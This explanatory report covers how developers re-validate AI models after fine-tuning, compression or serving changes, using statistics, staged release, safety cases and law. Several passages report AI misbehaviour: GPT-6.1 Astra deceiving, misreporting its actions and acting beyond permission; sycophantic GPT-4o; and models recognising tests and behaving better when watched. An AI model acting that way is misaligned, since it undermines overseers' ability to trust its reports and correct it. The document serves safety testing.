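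If two models failed on exactly the same requests equally often, their results would have a correlation of 1. After a correction for sampling noise, the averages were:

| What the two models had in common | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pre-training run | 0.984 |
| The same pre-training data and seed, but separate runs | 0.844 |
| The same pre-training data, but different seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither the data nor the run | 0.779 |

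The second row, which comes from only one set of data, shows that a developer can't recreate a model by reusing its seed. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the total. With three significant figures, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Graphics chips don't always add in the same order, and over a long training run these small differences can grow into different weights.

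Models from one pre-training run resemble parts from one production batch. A researcher who fine-tunes a single base model 14 times learns how much the results of fine-tuning vary, but little about how the same correction would affect another base model. That may be enough for a developer correcting an existing model, because the base model stays the same. The results are less useful when the developer pre-trains a successor.

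Safety training still affected how often a model failed overall. The order of the safety-training examples accounted for 19 per cent of the variation between models, the pre-training run for 32 per cent and the data for 49 per cent, though all three estimates are rough. None of these models had more than a billion weights, far fewer than the leading chatbots have.

### A fault that every copy shares

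Suppose a company has a million users, and a certain fault harms one in 1,000 of the people whose product has it. If one in five units from a factory has the fault, it harms about 200 people. If one in five training runs produces the fault and the company gives every user the model from a single run, the fault harms either about 1,000 people or nobody. The average is 200 in both cases, but the harm varies more with the AI model.

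A second copy of the model is also a poor backup, because it has the same fault. The A320neo had a similar problem when both engines had the same faulty change. However, a company can replace the weights on its own servers in about a day, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, whereas surgeons couldn't safely replace most of the faulty heart valves. Copies that other people have downloaded are much harder to replace.

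### Identical weights, different answers

A company's servers process many requests at once, in batches of varying size. *Vosti* (2026) explains that chips may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, so identical weights can give slightly different results. When two possible next words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

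The effect on test scores is usually small. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) lists how much four models' accuracy varied across hardware and batch settings. The standard deviation was at most 1.6 percentage points on a set of 500 mathematics problems. It reached 8.4 points, or about two and a half problems, for one model on AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 problems.

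Whether a model refuses a request can vary too. Developers can set a model's *temperature*, which controls how randomly it chooses words. According to *The Instability of Safety* (2025), models switched between refusing and complying on 19.4 per cent of harmful requests at a temperature of 1. Even at zero, where a model should always choose the most probable word, they switched on 7.8 per cent. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) tested whether changes in batch size damage refusals more than other abilities and found no such pattern that held across models.

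### Compression and merging

Companies often compress a finished model so it needs less memory. In *post-training quantization*, they round the weights to a less precise format without retraining the model. A 4-bit format has only 16 possible values, so many different weights become equal.

Compression sometimes makes a model less safe. *Silent Alarm* (2026) describes earlier findings that compression can either weaken or strengthen a model's tendency to refuse, and that moderate 4-bit compression sometimes preserves or improves its trustworthiness. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) calls the evidence on post-training quantization inconclusive. Methods that also train the model during compression tend to reduce safety more consistently. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) adds that compression affects different kinds of safety unevenly, so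 a refusal test can't replace tests of the other kinds. *Q-realign* (2026) proposes using compression as a repair, by adjusting the rounding to restore safety lost in fine-tuning.

Rounding can also erase much of a correction. Sandha and colleagues found this when they merged a small update into Nemotron-3.5 by adding it to the original weights and rounding the sum. In a more compressed version of the model, none of the values stored in 4 bits changed.

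A developer could easily miss this. Sandha and colleagues also tested ordinary low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which rounds only after training. After merging, that version scored 63.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 63.3 for the original model on the same set-up, yet it loaded and ran normally and the software reported no error. The successful version scored 69.1, a gain of 5.8 points over the original model on the same set-up. Sandha and colleagues report a larger gain of 8.4 points, measured against NVIDIA's own figure for the original model.

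Keeping the update separate doesn't guarantee that it works either. An earlier update was supposed to change 232 parts of the model, but the serving software skipped 80 of them, again without reporting an error.

### Anthropic's sampling fix

In August 2025, Anthropic made a correction that worsened some of its Claude models without changing their weights. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces the fault to the code that picks each next word, which failed only on TPUs, chips designed by Google.

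In December 2024 the company noticed that this code occasionally dropped the most probable word. Part of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and part used 32-bit ones, so the most probable word could differ between two steps. Engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, because they believed they no longer needed it.

Removing the workaround also exposed an older fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. To save time, the code used an approximate method to find the most probable words. The compiler fault sometimes made this method return completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and models. This was an unmasked fault, like the pump bearing that nobody noticed until the bracket stopped cracking.

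Anthropic confirmed that the fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it might have affected Opus 3 and Sonnet 4. It undid the change for Haiku on 4 September and for Opus on 12 September, after users reported problems. It never reproduced the fault on Sonnet but undid the change there too. Engineers then switched to an exact method, which was only slightly slower.

The company had run its usual tests and tried changes on a small group of users first. It says the tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and partly because the results were noisy. The fault also appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. An unrelated fault was sending some requests to the wrong servers at the same time, including 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, which made users' complaints harder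 to interpret.

Random variation in test scores can hide a small fault. If a model normally answered 80 per cent of 1,000 questions correctly and a fault spoiled 1 per cent of its answers, the score would drop by about 0.8 points, which is less than the test's standard error of 1.3 points. Engineers would find the fault more easily by running the same calculation on two kinds of chip and comparing the results. Anthropic's example of the compiler fault gave the right answer on an ordinary processor but the wrong one on a TPU.

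### Testing a recipe and testing a released model

Developers have to test several runs to find out whether a training recipe is safe. If one run in five has a fault, testing a single run misses it 80 per cent of the time, and testing n independent runs misses it with probability 0.8ⁿ.

| Runs tested | Chance of missing a fault in 1 run in 5 | Chance of missing a fault in 1 run in 20 |
|---|---|---|
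| 1 | 80% | 95% |
| 2 | 64% | 90% |
| 5 | 33% | 77% |
| 14 | 4% | 49% |

Developers therefore need 14 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the more common fault, and 59 for the rarer one. This assumes that the test always detects a faulty run. If it detects only 70 per cent of them, developers need 20 runs instead of 14 for the more common fault. Asking one model more questions doesn't replace extra runs. Schreiber and Goldstein judged more than a million answers, but with two seeds for each model they would have had a 64 per cent chance of missing a fault that affects one run in five.

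Fourteen runs may be practical for a short fine-tuning job but not for pre-training. Chang and colleagues cite an experiment in which pre-training a model with 7 billion weights took about 15,000 chip-hours, so 14 such runs would take about 210,000.

A developer who only wants to know whether one model is fit for release doesn't need 14 runs. Suppose again that one run in five is faulty, and that a test catches 90 per cent of faulty models and never rejects a good one. Of every 100 models, 80 are good and pass, while 2 of the 20 faulty ones also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 2 in 82 chance of being faulty, or 2.4 per cent. If the developer tests one run and releases another from the same recipe, the released model's chance of being faulty is still 20 per cent.

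A factory that makes a million valves can't break each one to measure its strength, but an AI developer can test the single set of weights that users will get. The test has to cover those weights after merging and compression, on every kind of chip that will run them. Repeating the training, even with the same recipe and seed, produces a different model that needs its own test.

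## How should a changed AI model be re-validated?

After any further training, developers should assume that every behaviour of a model may have changed, and compare the new model with the old one prompt by prompt before releasing it. Fine-tuning can shift weights throughout the model, so AI developers, unlike aircraft engineers, can almost never show that a change has left part of the system unaffected. There is some evidence for most steps of the procedure below, but nobody has compared the whole procedure with a simpler one.

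### Record every change

Developers first list everything that differs between the old and new models, including the training examples, the reward, the starting weights, the random seed, the standing instructions and the software that runs the model. Without this list, they may not be able to trace a new fault or restore the old version exactly.

The list should cover the tests as well. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) examines when models give in to users who push back. It reports that some of its statistical thresholds moved by up to 0.02 between runs with the same seed, because the program went through the questions in a different order each time. A developer could easily mistake a shift like that for an effect of training.

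### Forecast side effects from the training data

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the side effects of fine-tuning before any training. They fine-tuned 17 models on a total of 32 datasets and measured 16 failure modes, such as sycophancy and deception. For each one, they wrote 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one bad answer. The forecaster had to estimate how likely it was that fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would make a given failure mode clearly more common.

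Their best forecaster uses four signals. An AI agent reads the dataset and reports any patterns that might corrupt a model. A second step scores how strongly the data pushes towards the failure mode in question, and how strongly it pushes towards any failure mode at all. The other two signals are how often the failure mode appeared in earlier fine-tuning experiments, and how often the model already shows it. The forecaster multiplies each signal by a weight learned from the earlier experiments, adds the results and a constant to get z, and converts z to a probability:

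probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Chen, Lee and colleagues tested the forecaster on datasets absent from its training data and on five models stronger than any in that data. When given one case in which the failure mode had appeared and one in which it hadn't, the forecaster assigned a higher probability of failure to the first about 80 per cent of the time. It classified 69.7 per cent of cases correctly on a test set with equal numbers of both.

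The forecaster's Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), was 0.134, where lower is better. The failure mode appeared in about 22 per cent of the test cases, so always forecasting 0.22 would have scored 0.22 × 0.78 = 0.172. The forecaster's score was a little over a fifth lower than that. Leading language models did much worse when simply asked for a forecast, and models asked to predict their own behaviour did slightly worse than chance.

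These figures make the forecaster useful for deciding where to look, but not for approving a dataset. Suppose it is right 70 per cent of the time, both when a failure mode will appear and when it won't. If a failure mode will appear in 22 of 100 cases, the forecaster would flag about 15 of those and 23 harmless ones. It would clear the other 62, but a failure mode would still appear in about 7 of them. A clean forecast would therefore lower the chance of a failure mode from 22 to about 11 per cent.

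The experiments covered only supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples at a time, so they can't show whether the method works for reinforcement learning. The researchers had planted bad behaviour in many of the datasets, whereas the data for a correction usually looks good. The forecaster could also miss a hidden link between two behaviours, because the link may come from the model's earlier training data.

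Chen, Lee and colleagues also used the signals to remove suspicious examples from a real set of chat data. On the multiple-choice questions, the filtered data added the least misalignment in all four models, though it tied with a simpler filter in one. In longer conversations with an automated auditor, the advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Test changes singly and together

In an invented example, developers make three changes to a model and won't release a version that flatters users in more than 10 per cent of test conversations. Each change can be present or absent, which gives 2³ = 8 versions, including the original.

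| Changes included | Flattering answers |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| A | 6% |
| B | 6% |
| C | 5% |
| A and B | 20% |
| A and C | 6% |
| B and C | 6% |
| A, B and C | 21% |

Changes A, B and C each pass when tested alone. Testing all three together would reveal the problem but not which changes cause it. Testing every combination shows that A and B cause it jointly and that C is harmless.

OpenAI tested the changes in its sycophantic GPT-4o update singly and all together, which couldn't show whether a particular pair was at fault.

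Training all eight versions also gives a more precise estimate of each change's effect, because four versions contain the change and four don't. If scores vary by chance between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, comparing one run with another gives a standard error of 2 × √2 = 2.8 points. Comparing the average of four runs with the average of another four gives 2 × √(1/4 + 1/4) = 1.4 points. Averaging can hide an effect that appears only in one combination of changes, so developers still have to look at each version's result.

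Testing every combination of ten changes would take 1,024 versions. Developers can test only 22 by choosing the original, each change alone, each set of nine and all ten together. If removing one change makes the fault disappear, they can release the other nine after testing that version fully. This plan works badly if several pairs of changes each cause the same fault, because removing any one change would then leave the fault in place.

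### Compare the models prompt by prompt

Suppose developers give the old and new models the same 1,000 prompts. The old model passes 900 and the new one 920, which looks like a modest improvement. The individual results might be:

| | New model passes | New model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model passes | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Old model fails | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

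The change repaired 70 failures and introduced 50. One in 18 of the prompts that used to work no longer does.

McNemar's test shows whether the net gain could be luck. It ignores the 880 prompts on which the models agree. If neither model is better, each of the other 120 is equally likely to be a repair or a new failure, like a coin toss. With b repairs and c new failures, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (70 − 50)² / 120 = 3.33

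If the models were equally good, a result at least this uneven would occur about 7 per cent of the time. The net gain is therefore uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a loss of 0.1 percentage points to a gain of 4.1.

Researchers use slightly different versions of the test. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives 3.01 here. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares models of Yiddish, calculates the coin-toss probability exactly. Both methods raise the probability to about 8 per cent.

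The same rise from 900 to 920 would be much stronger evidence if it came from 25 repairs and 5 new failures. The statistic would be 13.3, with a probability of about 3 in 10,000. A developer who saw only the totals couldn't tell these cases apart. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, which studies models that give in to pushback, found that two types of pushback had overall success rates less than one percentage point apart. But among the questions where only one type worked, one type succeeded about three times for every ten successes of the other.

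Prompt-by-prompt results also let developers choose between two fixes by comparing what each one breaks. *RAGFlip* (2026) makes this comparison for search systems that find documents for a language model. It counts "negative flips", queries where the old system found the supporting documents and the new one didn't, and tests whether one replacement causes more of them than another.

Some apparent repairs and new failures happen by chance, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a model has a 90 per cent chance of passing each prompt, running it twice on 1,000 prompts would produce about 90 "repairs" and 90 "new failures" with no change to the model. Developers should therefore first run the old model twice and compare the results. They can then repeat each of the 50 failed prompts, perhaps 20 times on each model. A prompt that the new model fails 18 times and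 the old model fails once is a real regression.

Very small effects can also be statistically significant without mattering. Chen, Lee and colleagues found that with 200 questions and 20 answers to each, a shift of about half a percentage point could be statistically significant. They counted a failure mode as worse only if the increase was also larger than the drift that harmless fine-tuning caused in the same model. A developer can do the same by training a comparison model on ordinary data, which shows how much of the change comes from the correction itself.

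Someone still has to read the 50 new failures, even if the statistic is favourable. If 48 are answers in the wrong format and two recommend lethal doses of medicine, the developer shouldn't release the model. If 30 of the 50 are in Portuguese, the correction has probably made the model worse in that language.

### Look for faults that no test covers

Developers need a held-out evaluation because they usually try several versions of a correction and keep the one with the best score. Suppose ten versions are equally good and the score has a standard error of 1.3 points. The winner will look about 2 points better than it is because it had the luckiest result. A held-out test doesn't have this bias because it played no part in the choice, but it loses its value if developers keep adjusting the model based on its results.

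Held-out questions can still miss a fault that nobody has thought of. The main reply to this objection is open-ended probing, in which people or other AI models use the new model freely and report anything odd. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite some expert testers' doubts, and afterwards announced several changes to its checks:

- Hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems can each block a launch, even if the evidence is indirect or a matter of judgement and the trial with users looks good.
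- Spot checks and hands-on testing count for more in the final decision.
- Some updates may go first to users who volunteer to try them and give feedback.
- The company will improve its automated tests and its trials with users, and check more closely whether models follow its published principles for their behaviour.
- It will announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

These changes address what went wrong, but testers could still miss the next fault. Several months later, OpenAI's models started mentioning goblins more often, and the behavior still reached users. Relying on testers' impressions could also block good corrections, because people can find something odd in almost any model. Developers can reduce that risk by treating an impression as a reason to write a new test. If testers say the model "feels" off, developers can collect the conversations that bothered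 them and compare the old and new models on similar ones.

Developers can also search for differences between the old and new models without deciding in advance what counts as a fault. For example, "goblin" would stand out in a list of words that had become much more common in the new model's answers. Hahm and colleagues suggest looking for hidden links between behaviours by testing a model under a range of instructions and after further fine-tuning, since its current behaviour may not reveal them.

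### Release in stages and keep the old model ready

If OpenAI had limited the GPT-4o update to 1 per cent of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users for the first week, about 5 million people would have had it when its sycophancy became clear. But a staged release helps only if developers measure something that the fault would make worse, and users' approval isn't enough to detect sycophancy.

OpenAI took about a day to restore the old model because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. Developers should rehearse switching back to an old model and keep its instructions and serving software, since the old weights may behave differently with new instructions or software.

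OpenAI now also releases models in stages, based on what they can affect. Under its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model starts in a sealed research environment with no live internet access, then goes to employees for practical work, and then to the public. It must pass a safety review before each move. The company says these requirements slow its releases.

### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

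In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had done badly in internal tests. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and at times failed to report accurately what it had done. The model also carried on with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

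The model had also become better at avoiding "laziness", or stopping before finishing a task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep a model within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that "there's a trade-off" for anything to do with safety and alignment.

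Training against laziness may plausibly have taught the model to overstep its limits, because a model that tries to overcome every obstacle may treat a missing permission the same way. But OpenAI had not yet investigated the cause when it made the announcement. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations but doesn't name them, so outsiders can't judge how large the regression was.

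Comparing a new model with its predecessor can therefore stop a release. OpenAI found these faults because it had tests for deception and for staying within scope, but it had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025. The decision is good evidence for testing for known failure modes, but little evidence of how well the company finds unfamiliar ones.

### Safety cases before training continues

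A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable). It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because OpenAI doesn't yet expect to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

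*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, describes how the review would work. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. The company must also have a plan for pausing every affected run if a new problem, such as a security hole, undermines the case.

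Safety cases could make re-validation easier because they connect each claim to its evidence. Suppose a developer tests a chatbot to support the claim that it won't give lethal doses, then fine-tunes it. The developer can see from the safety case that this claim needs a new test, while a claim about the data centre's locks probably doesn't.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise earlier proposals for AI safety cases for concentrating on whether a finished model is safe to release. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, not merely because it didn't crash in tests. Feakins and colleagues argue that a safety case should cover a system from the start of development until it goes out of use.

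OpenAI's proposal partly meets this criticism by covering training. But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model. Feakins and colleagues warn against splitting safety cases by stage because decisions at one stage affect the others. The safety reviews OpenAI described in November also cover later stages, but this doesn't amount to a single continuous argument.

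A safety case can also become "paper safety", a document that people write to justify a decision they have already made. Feakins and colleagues cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases harm developers' reasoning and developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. They reply that a good safety case gathers evidence about risks throughout development. The dissenting report may help, but its author works for the same company and may be reluctant to delay a colleague's project.

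### What the law requires after a change

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model and the provider's later versions of it as one model if they come from the same large pre-training run. A different company that modifies the model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For most models, that company's duties cover only the modification.

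Few corrections come near this threshold. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight per token, so fine-tuning a model with 100 billion weights on 6,000 answers of 500 tokens each takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ calculations. If the original training took 3 × 10²⁵, the threshold is 10²⁵, more than five million times as many. Yet fine-tuning on 6,000 programming answers was enough to make GPT-4o misaligned. The Commission calls its threshold indicative, but the amount of computation is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed.

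Companies that make the most capable models have further duties, because the EU considers that these models pose "systemic" risks. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires a safety report for each such model. Signatories must update the report if a change materially undermines their reasons for considering the risks acceptable. If the change is deliberate, they must finish the new risk assessment before the changed model reaches the market.

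California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires developers of frontier models to publish a report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must also publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they decide whether a modification is substantial.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, describes the company's approach to both sets of rules. OpenAI will update a model's report under the EU code if, for example, further training materially changes the model's capabilities, a new use materially increases the risk, or a serious incident occurs. It will also consider updating the reports on its most capable models every six months, but won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, a more capable model is due within a month, or the model is similarly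 safe or safer. OpenAI may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model. The framework's section on model reports doesn't define a "substantial" modification for California.

These rules would miss many side effects of corrections. OpenAI's framework covers severe harms, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes a billion dollars in damage. A sycophantic update would probably not require a new report, though it could harm many users. A correction can also change how a model behaves without making it more capable.

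OpenAI's latest proposal has a similar gap. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported in December that the company wants developers to prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to cross a capability threshold. OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model could become much more deceptive while its perplexity stayed the same, so developers would also need to prove their safeguards are adequate when a model's behaviour changes.

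### Models that recognise tests

Some models can tell when they are being tested and behave better as a result. This is a particular problem after a correction, because the new model may be better at recognising tests rather than better behaved. Suppose both models misbehave 5 per cent of the time when they don't recognise a test and never when they do. If the old model recognises 20 per cent of the tests, it misbehaves in 4 per cent of all tests. If the new one recognises 60 per cent, it misbehaves in only 2 per cent. The correction seems to have halved the fault, but both models would still misbehave 5 per cent of the time in ordinary use.

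Chen, Lee and colleagues warn that developers who add safety training after each failure can overfit the model to their tests, and may even teach it to hide its misbehaviour.

The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends measuring how often models recognise tests and blocking training or release when the rate exceeds a set limit. If developers know which tests a model recognised, they can compare the two models on the rest. In the example, both would misbehave in 5 per cent of those tests. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. OpenAI therefore also recommends hiding a model's reasoning from automated graders, so that training doesn't teach the model to leave out whatever would lower its score.

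Developers can also make tests more realistic, for example by basing them on real requests, and keep monitoring the model after release. Monitoring catches misbehaviour only after it has happened, so it works best while the release is still limited to a small first stage.

### The cost of repeating everything

Full re-validation is expensive. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's stricter security requirements caused significant costs and delays to its research, and that monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

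Developers can compare the original and changed models with far fewer answers by testing in two steps. Giving both models 1,000 prompts 20 times each takes 40,000 answers. If developers instead give each model every prompt once and the results differ on 120 prompts, repeating only those prompts 20 times on each model brings the total to 2,000 + 4,800 = 6,800 answers. This method can miss new failures, because a prompt whose failure rate has risen from 0 to 20 per cent will still pass the single trial four times in five.

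Developers can also try a correction in a small training run first. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained and evaluated at a smaller scale. A small run can rule out a bad correction with less compute, but a good result may not carry over to a longer run or a larger model.

Skipping tests because a change looks minor is risky. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle, and later concluded that no launch is really "small". If the old model is safe enough to keep using, developers can leave it in place while they test the correction. If it isn't, they can restrict the dangerous feature until the new model passes, for instance by blocking questions about doses.
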